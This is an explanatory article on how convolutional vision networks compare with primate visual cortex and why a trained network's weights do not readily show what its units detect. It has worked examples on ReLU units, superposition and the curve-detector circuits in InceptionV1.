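# Human-like vision in neural networks and the problem of reading what they have learned from their weights

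## Artificial units, biological neurons and the meaning of human-like vision

An artificial neural network for vision is a computer program that takes in the brightness values of an image and outputs a label, such as "starfish" or "teapot". It computes the label through millions of small sums, in an arrangement that engineers took from the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight. After training on labelled photographs, the network contains elements that respond to edges and, further in, elements that respond to parts of objects or to faces. Neuroscientists had found cells with similar responses in cats and monkeys long before, and these networks have since become the leading models of how primates recognise objects. However, people can look up every number in a network and still not know what a given element detects.

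### One unit, worked by hand

The elements are units. A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products along with one further constant, the bias. If the total is positive, the unit outputs it; otherwise the unit outputs zero. That last rule goes by the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit, and the output is the unit's activation. For nine inputs:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉ + b)

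Suppose the inputs are a three-by-three patch of a grey image, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and the patch brightens from left to right:

```
patch               weights
0.1   0.5   0.9     -1   0   +1
0.1   0.5   0.9     -1   0   +1
0.1   0.5   0.9     -1   0   +1
```

Each row contributes −0.1 + 0 + 0.9 = 0.8, so the three rows make 2.4. With a bias of −0.5 the total is 1.9, and the activation is 1.9 as well. Other patches give other results with the same weights and bias:

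| Patch | Weighted sum | With bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge, dark on the left | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| The same edge, dark on the right | −2.4 | −2.9 | 0 |
| Faint vertical edge (0.45 to 0.55) | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Uniform, all 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Horizontal edge, dark at the top | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

So this unit detects a vertical edge with its dark side on the left. The weights sum to zero, so uniform light cancels out at any brightness, and the bias acts as a threshold that faint edges fail to reach. Anyone can work this out from the nine weights alone, but this is about as easy as reading a unit from its weights gets.

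A network applies the same nine weights at every position in the image. This small grid of weights is called a filter. Its outputs form a new grid, called a feature map, that records how strongly the pattern appears at each place. A layer is a set of filters that all work on the same input, and the next layer applies its filters to the resulting feature maps. If the first layer has 64 filters, a three-by-three filter in the second has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, and each weight multiplies the activation of a first-layer unit instead of a pixel's brightness. A second-layer unit also depends on a larger area of the image, five pixels by five. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that its activation depends on, or the pattern in that part that affects it.

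Many networks put a pooling step between layers. Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small block of a map, so a pattern can often shift by a pixel or so without changing the output. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, describes the usual structure of these convolutional networks as several rounds of filtering, ReLU and pooling, followed by layers in which every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer, and finally one unit per category.

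Nobody chooses the weights. They normally start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The network processes a labelled image, and a formula called the loss, L, measures how wrong its answer was. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

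Here η is the learning rate, a small number, say 0.1. Suppose that in the example a higher activation would have lowered the loss, with ∂L/∂a = −0.2. While the unit is active, ∂L/∂w is ∂L/∂a times the input. A weight on a bright pixel (input 0.9) therefore changes from 1 to 1.018, and a weight on a dark pixel (input 0.1) from −1 to −0.998. If the ReLU had output zero, neither weight would have changed. In a real network, the adjustment sums the contributions from every position where the filter is applied, usually over a batch of images.

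AlexNet, the eight-layer network that made the method famous in 2012, was trained this way on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories. It has 60 million parameters (weights and biases), according to Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. The loss depends only on the network's final answer, and nothing in the procedure specifies what any unit inside the network should detect.

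### From V1 to IT

The layout of filters and pooling goes back to an accidental discovery in a basement at Johns Hopkins. In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting spots of light onto the retina, but the cells did not respond. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recounted that some hours into one unusually stable recording, a cell began to fire rapidly as they were inserting a glass slide with a black dot on it. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow cast by the edge of the glass rather than to the dot, and it fired only when the shadow lay within a narrow range of angles.

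Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, published the first of these findings, on neurons that they later named simple cells. A simple cell's receptive field has regions where light raises the firing rate and regions where light lowers it, separated by straight boundaries. Diffuse light over the whole field produced no response, and neither did a line at right angles to the orientation that produced the strongest response. These results from living cells match the last two rows of the table above.

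Complex cells also respond to lines at one orientation, but the line can fall anywhere in the receptive field. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell collects the signals of several simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions. The exact connections behind orientation selectivity were still unknown when Hubel described this idea in his Nobel lecture. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima turned the idea into a working model, the neocognitron, which alternated the two kinds of cell over several stages. Lindsay traces today's convolutional networks to this model. In these networks, filters correspond to simple cells and pooling corresponds to complex cells.

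These neurons are in V1, the primary visual cortex. The signals used in recognising objects travel from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a chain of areas called the ventral stream. In the standard outline, given in *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, V1 neurons respond to local oriented edges, V4 has neurons tuned to the curvature of an object's boundary, and IT neurons respond to more complex shapes over larger parts of the visual field. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, estimate that each area adds a delay of about 10 milliseconds and that much of IT is active about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye. In three studies they cite, IT receptive fields averaged between 10 and 25 degrees of visual angle.

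DiCarlo and colleagues argue that most IT neurons respond to many different images, though some are selective enough to be called a "face cell" or a "chair cell". One neuron that they present as typical responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 pictures of objects, with no obvious pattern in which ones.

*The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (Anthes, Thorat and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the idea of a relay, in which each area does its work once and passes on the result. The study recorded from V1, V4 and IT simultaneously while two macaques looked at 1,000 photographs from 100 categories. V4 activity at 46 milliseconds helped to predict IT activity at 74 milliseconds, and V4 activity at around 80 milliseconds helped to predict IT activity again about 40 milliseconds later. The IT activity predicted in the first period resembled the early layers of an 18-layer network,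 and the activity predicted in the second resembled the late layers. A decoder that used the average IT response identified the correct category 24.6% of the time, while one that used the response over time was right 42.5% of the time.

That fits poorly with the 2012 review by DiCarlo and colleagues, who concluded from earlier work that finer time slices added little information about an object's identity. The newer result is correlational and rests mainly on pooled electrical signals rather than the spikes of single neurons. Still, it points to something that a standard convolutional network lacks, because each image passes through the network's layers once and produces one activation per unit.

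### What electrodes and scanners pick up

A microelectrode, a fine wire or probe placed in brain tissue, picks up several signals at once. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, separates them by distance. Right at the tip, the electrode registers the spikes, or electrical impulses, of individual neurons. It also registers the combined spiking of small groups of neurons within 100 to 300 micrometres. The slower part of the signal, the local field potential, reflects activity around the synapses of a population up to about three millimetres away. A "recorded neuron" in a comparison with a network may therefore be one cell or a small group, so it is worth checking which.

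Modern implants record from many sites at once. Anthes and colleagues used 16 arrays of 64 electrodes in one of their monkeys. *An extensive dataset of spiking activity* reports responses in V1, V4 and IT to more than 25,000 natural images. These recordings are large by the standards of the field, but they cover a tiny share of the neurons in those areas.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, needs no surgery and covers the whole brain. It measures blood oxygen, which changes when nearby cells use more energy. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* estimates that one voxel can represent about a million brain cells. According to *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*, the blood response comes a few seconds after the neural activity, by which time the sequence from V1 to IT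 is long over. Logothetis adds a problem that better scanners will not fix. Experiments found strong blood responses where neurons had stopped spiking altogether, because input and local processing also use energy, so an active voxel need not contain neurons that are firing more.

Direct recordings from single neurons in people are rare, and Ojemann, Ramsey and Ojemann (2013), in *Relation between functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and single neuron*, explain that they usually come from patients with drug-resistant epilepsy. So at the level of single neurons, "human-like" mostly means "macaque-like". Using macaques in place of humans seems reasonable when comparing whole visual areas. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence*, compared recordings from V1, V2 and V4 in two macaques with human fMRI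 responses to the same images, and found that the areas corresponded in an orderly way. fMRI voxels are too coarse to show whether individual neurons also correspond.

### Accuracy, errors and internal responses

People call a network's vision human-like on any of three grounds. The network may label as many images correctly as people do. It may make similar errors to people, such as confusing the same pairs of categories. Or its internal activations may correspond in some way to the activity of biological neurons.

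xcorr's *How can a neural network be like the brain?*, a post on a neuroscience blog, lists some of the standards for calling a network brain-like. A very strict one requires a matching neuron for every unit. Another requires only that images which produce similar activity in the brain also do so in the network. A third accepts any match that weighted sums of units can achieve, and many published scores of similarity to the brain use this idea.

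Equal accuracy does not mean that a person and a network make the same errors. If each labels 80 of 100 images correctly, their 20 mistakes may fall on the same images or on entirely different ones. If the mistakes are independent, both will mislabel about four images. Similar errors do not imply equal accuracy either, since a network can confuse wolves with huskies, as people do, but five times as often. Giving a person's exact answer to every image would guarantee equal accuracy, but no network comes close to that. The match also depends on the level of detail. Lindsay cites a large study in which several networks matched people and monkeys in how they confused objects, but failed to predict behaviour image by image.

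High accuracy does not guarantee that a network's internal responses resemble the brain's. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared the accuracy of hundreds of networks with that of people on a version of ImageNet. 111 networks scored in the human range and four scored above it. Yet EVA-02, one of the four, matched neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex no better than a network from 2019. In a separate public benchmark, the match with IT improved with accuracy until networks got about 70% of ImageNet right, and then declined. Linsley and colleagues also cite studies in which networks' errors became more like people's as accuracy rose. If both trends hold, a network's errors can become more like people's while its internal responses become less like those in IT.

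Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, point out that two systems with very different internal representations can produce the same outputs. For example, a table listing one person's answer to every image in a test would reproduce all of that person's mistakes but contain nothing like visual area V4.

The reverse case is just as easy to construct. Scrambling the last layer's weights in a network whose middle layers match the brain well leaves every earlier activation unchanged but makes the labels meaningless. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* reports a milder case, in which a network's architecture alone produced some similarity to human brain activity, but the order of its layers matched the order of the visual areas only after training.

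### Full access, little understanding

Researchers have much fuller access to an artificial network than physiologists have to a brain. Barrett and colleagues note that a researcher can record every unit's activation for any image, inspect all the weights, delete any unit and observe the effect, and consult a full record of the training. They still describe explaining how and why such networks work as a challenge. The three-by-three filter above was readable because its inputs were pixels. A weight deep in a network is harder to interpret because it multiplies the activation of another unit, which has to be explained first.

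Why is it still hard to say what a unit detects, when everything inside a network can be inspected? And what does comparison with the brain add, when the brain is far less accessible? The answer to the second question may well depend on the brain area. Physiologists understand V1 reasonably well, so if a unit behaves like a simple cell, they already have a description of what it does and decades of laboratory tests to check it against. Finding that a unit behaves like an IT neuron is much less informative, because nobody can yet say what most IT neurons detect either.

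## Why a trained network's weights do not show what it detects

The weights of a first-layer filter multiply pixel values, so people can view them as a picture. Drawing the three-by-three edge filter as nine squares, dark for −1, grey for 0 and light for +1, gives a small image of the edge that the unit detects. Many of AlexNet's first-layer filters look like patches of stripes or blobs of colour when drawn this way.

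Reading weights as pictures stops working in the second layer, where the weights apply to first-layer units instead of pixels. Suppose a second-layer unit has a weight of 0.8 on unit 12 and −0.6 on unit 31. If unit 12 detects vertical edges and unit 31 detects horizontal ones, the second-layer unit responds to vertical edges with no horizontal edge nearby. If unit 12 responds to green and unit 31 to red, the same weights make it respond to things that are green and not red. A reader can find out which is true by looking at the first-layer pictures. But a unit in the fifth layer has hundreds or thousands of weights on fourth-layer units, which have to be interpreted in the same way, and any mistake in describing those units carries over into the description of everything built on them.

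### Multiplying the weights together

Without the ReLU, multiplying the weights between a pixel and a later unit would always give the pixel's effect on that unit. If one unit doubles a pixel's brightness and the next triples the result, the pixel's effect on the second unit is six. A network of any depth would reduce to a single layer of weights on pixels, which people could view as pictures again. With the ReLU, multiplying the weights can give a badly wrong answer.

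Let x be the brightness on the right of a small patch minus the brightness on the left. Unit A has a weight of +1 on x, unit B has a weight of −1, and an output unit adds the two activations:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The output y is the size of x, whatever its sign. A outputs 0.8 and B outputs 0 when x is 0.8, and the two outputs are reversed when x is −0.8. In both cases y is 0.8, so the network detects an edge whichever side is dark. But multiplying the weights along the two routes gives +1 through A and −1 through B, which add up to zero. Someone who relied on this sum would conclude that x has no effect on y and that the network detects nothing.

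The multiplication gives the wrong result because A and B are never active together. Any one image activates a definite set of units, and with that set fixed, a network of ReLU layers acts as a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, which a computer can work out exactly. But that sum holds only for that image and others similar enough to activate the same units. A layer of 64 units has up to 2⁶⁴ on-off combinations, about 18 billion billion, though most would never occur. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in networks with millions of parameters, where a single unit's effect depends strongly on the image and on the activity of other units.

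### Different weights, same function

Two networks can also have different weights and give identical outputs for every image. The simplest way to create such a pair is to copy a network, reorder the units in one layer of the copy, and reorder the next layer's weights to match. A layer of 64 filters has 64! possible orders, or about 10⁸⁹. The order is arbitrary, so it doesn't affect the interpretation of a single network. But it makes networks harder to compare, because there is no reason to expect unit 12 in one network to correspond to unit 12 in another that started from different random weights.

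Rescaling is more of a nuisance. For any value of x,

3·ReLU(2x) = 0.3·ReLU(20x)

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change the network's output. For example, 3·ReLU(2x) = 0.3·ReLU(20x), since both sides equal 6 at x = 1 and 0 at any negative x. Someone looking for important connections by size would pick the 3 in the first version and the 20 in the second, even though the product of the two weights is 6 in both. The size of a weight is therefore meaningful only alongside the weights before or after it, or the unit's usual activation.

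Differences in order and scale are the mildest of these obstacles, because people can correct for them. But networks from separate training runs usually differ in other ways too. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite studies in which the overall algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and network size while the components that carried it out changed. In such a case, a correct reading of one network's weights would describe the algorithm in general, but its description of the units would apply only to that network.

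### Three features in two units

Unlike the units described so far, many units in trained networks have more than one meaning. For example, the same unit may respond to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Each feature has its own direction, which is a particular mixture of activations, and the directions overlap.

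A network with two units, A and B, can store three features this way. Take wheels, fur and lettering, and treat the activations of A and B as coordinates on a sheet of paper. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

- wheel: A = 0.87, B = 0.5
- fur: A = −0.87, B = 0.5
- lettering: A = 0, B = −1

For simplicity, A and B have no ReLU here and can output negative numbers. (A bias of 1 on each would keep all the activations in this example at zero or above, and the next layer could subtract it again.) Three units in the next layer read the features back out, each using its feature's arrow as its weights:

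wheel = ReLU(0.87A + 0.5B)
fur = ReLU(−0.87A + 0.5B)
lettering = ReLU(−B)

| In the image | A | B | Wheel sum | Fur sum | Lettering sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Fur | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Lettering | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Wheel and fur | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the readout recovers it exactly, because arrows at 120 degrees interfere by −0.5 (the cosine of the angle) and the ReLU turns that interference into zero. But neither A nor B stands for a feature. B responds equally to wheels and to fur, and A responds the same way to a furry thing with wheels as to a blank image.

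In the last row of the table, two features together come out at half strength, and all three together cancel completely. Superposition therefore suits features that seldom occur together, and most photographs contain only a few of the things a network has to recognise.

Suppose a "car" unit copies the wheel readout, with weights of 0.87 on A and 0.5 on B. Fur lowers this unit's sum by 0.5, because it lowers the sum through A by more than it raises it through B. But someone who had studied B and knew that fur activates it might see the positive weight from B to "car" and conclude that the network treats fur as evidence for a car. Reading the weight correctly requires knowing the directions, which the list of weights does not include.

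Gradient descent does not favour lining up a feature with a unit either. Rotating all three arrows together by any angle, and the readout weights with them, leaves every output, and therefore the loss, unchanged. A ReLU on A and B would remove some of this freedom, which may be one reason why certain units in real networks do line up with a single recognisable thing. Hu and colleagues cite one study that found such units and changed the network's behaviour by manipulating them.

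Polysemantic units do not prove superposition, because two units that represent only two features will also each respond to both if the features' directions are rotated 45 degrees from the units' axes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that sparse combinations of units, or of biological neurons, can be easier to interpret than their individual members. Superposition and simple rotation both predict this result, so it does not prove superposition either. Sparse autoencoders search for such directions automatically, but Hu and colleagues point out that the features these autoencoders find are not the only possible way to divide up a network's activity.

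A unit with a clear preference may also matter less than it appears to. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) reviews studies that found the selectivity of single units to be much less important for performance than neuroscientists had assumed. In these studies, strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance.

### A bar detector that measures curvature

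It can be hard to tell what a unit detects even when it has one clean receptive field. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to estimate a surface's curvature from its shading, using images of simple geometrical surfaces. The units inside it developed receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of cells in the visual cortex that physiologists commonly took to be edge or bar detectors and that nobody had previously connected with shading.

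A small calculation shows how one filter can serve both purposes. Take three weights in a row, −1, +2 and −1:

| Image | Brightness values | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Bright bar on a dark background | 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Rounded surface lit from the front | 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Uniform surface | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Steady change from dark to light | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0 |

An experimenter who tested this unit with bars would call it a bar detector. If the next layer used its output to estimate how quickly a surface bends, "curvature unit" would be a better name. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that a neuron's function is difficult to deduce from its receptive field alone, and that its connections to later neurons, which they called its projective field, matter too. Their result weakens the inference, for both networks and brains, that a unit is there to find edges if it responds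 like a simple cell, though it does not show that cells in V1 measure curvature.

Melander and colleagues measured units' activations together with their effects on the output. One formula for a unit's contribution to an output multiplies its activation by the rate at which the output changes as the activation rises. If a unit has an activation of 4 and that rate is −0.5, its contribution is −2, so the most active unit in a layer may be the one that most lowers a label's score. They applied a more stable version of this calculation to ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, for 50,000 ImageNet images. In early layers, a filter that raised the score of the network's chosen label at some positions tended to lower it about as much at others. This pattern faded in later layers.

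Melander and colleagues then looked for groups of filters that contributed together. For the category "black widow", switching off the 2% of filters they identified greatly reduced the network's accuracy on black widows but left other categories largely unaffected. Contributions can therefore show which filters a particular answer depends on. But to find those filters, they had to run the network on images as well as use its weights.

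### A chip with every connection traced

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) examined how far complete access to a system would take someone who did not already know how it works. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, which engineers understand completely. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. A simulation based on that wiring diagram could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

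The diagram, the chip's equivalent of a network's weights, was enough to run the games but did not explain how the chip worked. An algorithm for finding cell types in brain wiring sorted the transistors in part of the chip into several types, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

Jonas and Kording then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Each of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games when disabled, 1,565 had no effect, and 186 stopped only one game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that are not specific to any game. But neuroscientists often infer what a brain area does from what goes wrong when it is damaged, and by that reasoning they would wrongly conclude that some of the 186 were Donkey Kong transistors.

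Recording the transistors' activity worked no better. Some transistors switched on more often when the last pixel drawn had a certain brightness, much as a neuron responds most to a certain stimulus, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show directly helps set the brightness. When they summarised the activity of all the transistors with six signals, some of the six did follow real processes in the chip, namely its clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. That is still far from the explanation an engineering student learns, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to an adder made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

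The failure is partly due to the experiments. The chip was only starting up games, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they would have learned much more by disabling transistors if they could have controlled the exact code it was running. They add that someone who knew processors contain adders could have looked for them.

Terrence Sejnowski, who co-wrote the shading study, called the comparison between the chip and the brain "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He pointed out that brains vary in their responses, have spare circuits that take over when others fail, and have no program separate from their wiring. Other neuroscientists were kinder, including Anthony Zador, who thought that the chip study put into words what most thoughtful people in the field already believed. Sejnowski's objections apply only partly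 to a trained vision network. Like the chip, it normally gives the same activations every time it processes the same image. But it has no separate program, and everything it has learned about starfish and teapots is in its connections, as in a brain.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster objects that Jonas and Kording left out a powerful kind of experiment. An investigator could set the voltages on one transistor and watch its output, then do the same with a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates, then move up to circuits such as adders. Together with the wiring diagram, these experiments might lead to the description an engineer wants. The method requires modules to find, and Benster does not know whether the brain has them. The same doubt applies to a trained network, because engineers chose its layers but nobody designed modules inside them.

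Lindsay considers an artificial network better than a chip for testing these methods, because its units take weighted sums of many inputs, roughly as neurons do, and because nobody knows the answer in advance. Researchers who already know that a chip contains adders may credit a method with finding them when they were in fact relying on what they knew. With a network, they have to test a proposed explanation by using it to predict the result of a new experiment and then running the experiment. They can do this quickly and cheaply in a network, but often cannot do it in a brain.

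### Short code and millions of weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that a trained network has an explanation short enough to fit in a textbook. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people understand those lines well enough to teach them. But after training, the network consists of millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who could use them to explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

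Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on how far a system can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. They cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, which became difficult below about 100,000 parameters, and even the shrunken networks were unreadable. They think this is because the world is full of facts that no general principle yields. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A system that knows such facts has to store them.

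They also say that success would mean having an "intermediate language" for networks that let a programmer write a powerful image-recognition network directly, without training. They had no such language in 2019, though researchers have since read some visual circuits from their weights. Until one exists, they advise studying the architecture, the loss and the learning rule, which are already short enough to understand. They likewise advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

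The argument is strong against the hope of briefly describing everything a network knows, but weaker against the more modest aim of saying what one unit detects. No one can compress a dictionary into three rules, but people can still read its entries one at a time. Reading a network unit by unit would fail if the units made no sense separately, and superposition is a reason to worry that they don't.

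There is some evidence that shorter descriptions exist. Lindsay's earlier review cites a study in which researchers could predict as many as 95% of a network's weights from the other 5%. However, 5% of AlexNet's parameters is still three million numbers, and having fewer numbers does not necessarily make a network easier to understand. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a more promising case, a network of 5,000 units whose connections restrict its activity to six dimensions, which an analyst can find by recording the activity. That network is linear, though, so it lacks the on-off switching that makes vision networks hard to read. In her 2022 paper, Lindsay says it is reasonable to expect that both networks and brains have some description shorter than the full list of weights and activations, but she does not guarantee that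 it will be satisfying.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) treats the study of how networks learn as complementary to the study of what they have learned. In its account, researchers who take trained networks apart have mostly described their mechanisms, and a theory of learning could explain why training produces those mechanisms.

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner distinguish two reasons why a network can be hard to understand. Training produces the weights without an explanation, and the explanation, once found, may be too complicated to grasp. Patient analysis after training can solve the first problem but not the second. Crook and Kästner add that neuroscientists want to understand vision, and that a network can help them do so even if the network itself is hard to understand.

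## Visual circuits that have been read from their weights

In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who could explain a trained network from its weights. Within a year, a group at OpenAI had explained parts of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google researchers built in 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes several circuits in the network, each a set of units and the weights that connect them. The circuit the group studied most closely detects curves.

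### From edges to curves in five layers

The fifth layer of InceptionV1 contains ten units that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most to curves at one angle, and between them the ten cover most of the circle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, found simpler curve units in the two layers before. The whole construction goes roughly like this:

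1. The first layer consists mostly of filters for edges and for contrasts of colour. The edge filters usually come in pairs, one the negative of the other.
2. The second layer adds the outputs of such pairs. Its units detect an edge whichever side is dark, by the same method as the small network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).
3. In the third layer, three-by-three filters join edges end to end. Some units detect longer lines, and others detect tiny curves.
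4. The fourth layer assembles these into early curve detectors. They respond to a curve at one angle but also, weakly, to the same curve turned upside down.
5. The fifth layer combines early curves and lines into the ten final detectors, which no longer have the weak second response.

The last step is the easiest to see in the weights. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each early curve unit to each final detector. When the two have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid trace out the curve itself. When they have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. Here is a simplified version for a detector of arches, with invented numbers:

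```
from early arches                from early bowls
0     0     0     0     0        0     0     0     0     0
0     0.5   0.5   0.5   0        0    -0.4  -0.4  -0.4   0
0.5   0     0     0     0.5     -0.4   0     0     0    -0.4
0     0     0     0     0        0     0     0     0     0
0     0     0     0     0        0     0     0     0     0
```

Suppose that an early unit outputs 1 at every square where a curve of its own orientation passes, 0.2 for a curve of the opposite orientation and 0.5 for a straight line. With a bias of −0.5, the detector gives:

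| Image | Through early arches | Through early bowls | With bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch along the five squares | 2.5 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Straight line along the second row | 0.75 | −0.6 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Bowl crossing the arch at two squares | 0.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, the straight line would activate the unit too, since 0.75 − 0.5 is 0.25. The real circuit is more complicated. For instance, an early unit whose angle is slightly off often has stronger weights on the side of the curve that it fits better. But the ten detectors use nearly the same weights, rotated, so someone who understands one detector understands most of how the others work.

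### Naming the inputs

The reader can interpret the grid on the left only by knowing that its inputs are early arches. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare the problem to taking apart a compiled computer program, where an engineer has to name the stored values before the instructions make sense. They name each unit with a feature visualisation, an image that a computer has optimised to activate the unit strongly.

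The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal position, vertical position, input unit and output unit. The weights between one input unit and one output unit form a two-dimensional grid, which can be drawn as an image. Voss and colleagues pick an output unit, find the input units with the largest weights to it, and draw the grid for each beside a picture that identifies the input unit. They can also generate an image of the pattern that all the weights at one position detect together. For a unit that detects cars, these images show windows at the upper positions and wheels at the lower ones.

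The method also works on some larger circuits. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads through two mirrored sets of units, which inhibit each other over three layers. Units in the next stage respond to a head facing either way. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because fur, eyes and snout in any arrangement would have been easier to detect.

### Building the detectors again by hand

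People are good at finding patterns in pictures, so a convincing explanation of a network's weights could still be wrong. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested theirs by rebuilding InceptionV1's curve detectors without training. They wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, following the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1. When they showed drawn curves to both sets of units, the activations of the handmade units approximated those of the originals across a range of radii and angles.

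This is impressive for a circuit of around 50,000 parameters. But the handmade detectors did not tolerate changes in colour and texture the way the originals do. So the algorithm is enough to detect drawn curves, but the network must do something more to detect curves in photographs. Part of that extra processing may happen in the many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues say they do not understand.

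Researchers can also test their understanding of a circuit by predicting how an edit to the original network will change its behavior, then making the edit. When the OpenAI group removed a unit for right-facing heads and necks, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right.

### Expanded weights

InceptionV1 does not actually store the five-by-five grids that connect early curves to curve detectors. Between the two lies a bottleneck, a step that squeezes many feature maps into a few to save computation. Its units are often polysemantic, so Voss and colleagues skip them by multiplying the weights on either side. They call the results expanded weights. If i is an early unit, k a later one and j any unit between them:

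expanded weight from i to k = Σⱼ w(i→j) × w(j→k)

For a particular image, the effect of a small change in i on k is slightly different:

actual effect of i on k = Σⱼ w(i→j) × gⱼ × w(j→k)

Here gⱼ is 1 if unit j is active and 0 if the ReLU sets its output to zero. Expanded weights are only approximate because they treat every gⱼ as 1.

Sometimes the approximation reveals a simpler structure. One unit in the fifth layer connects most strongly to several units that each compare black and white with colour, and the separate weights are hard to understand. Expanding the weights back one more layer shows that these units together detect an absence of colour in the centre of the receptive field.

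The approximation fails when the products cancel, as they did in the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). InceptionV1 has boundary detectors that respond to a change between fine and smooth texture, whichever side is fine. In their expanded weights, fine texture wrongly appears to have no effect. To catch such cases, Voss and colleagues suggest finding the largest effect that i can ever have on k or calculating the effect for individual images, both of which require running the network.

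### Layers without a ReLU

Since the ReLU causes so much of the trouble, some researchers have replaced it. A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them:

output = (w·x)(v·x)

There is no on-off switch, so the same formula holds for every image. The output depends on products of pairs of inputs, and one number per pair describes it completely. In the simplest case the unit multiplies the brightness of two pixels, and the product splits into two squares:

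x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

For brightnesses of 0.6 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.6, as it should be. The sum of the two pixels raises the output, and any difference between them lowers it. The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are eigenvectors of the table of pairs, and their eigenvalues determine the size and sign of each term. A layer with hundreds of inputs works the same way:

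output = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

An analyst can sort the terms by size and look at the largest. Because of the squaring, a pattern and its photographic negative have the same effect.

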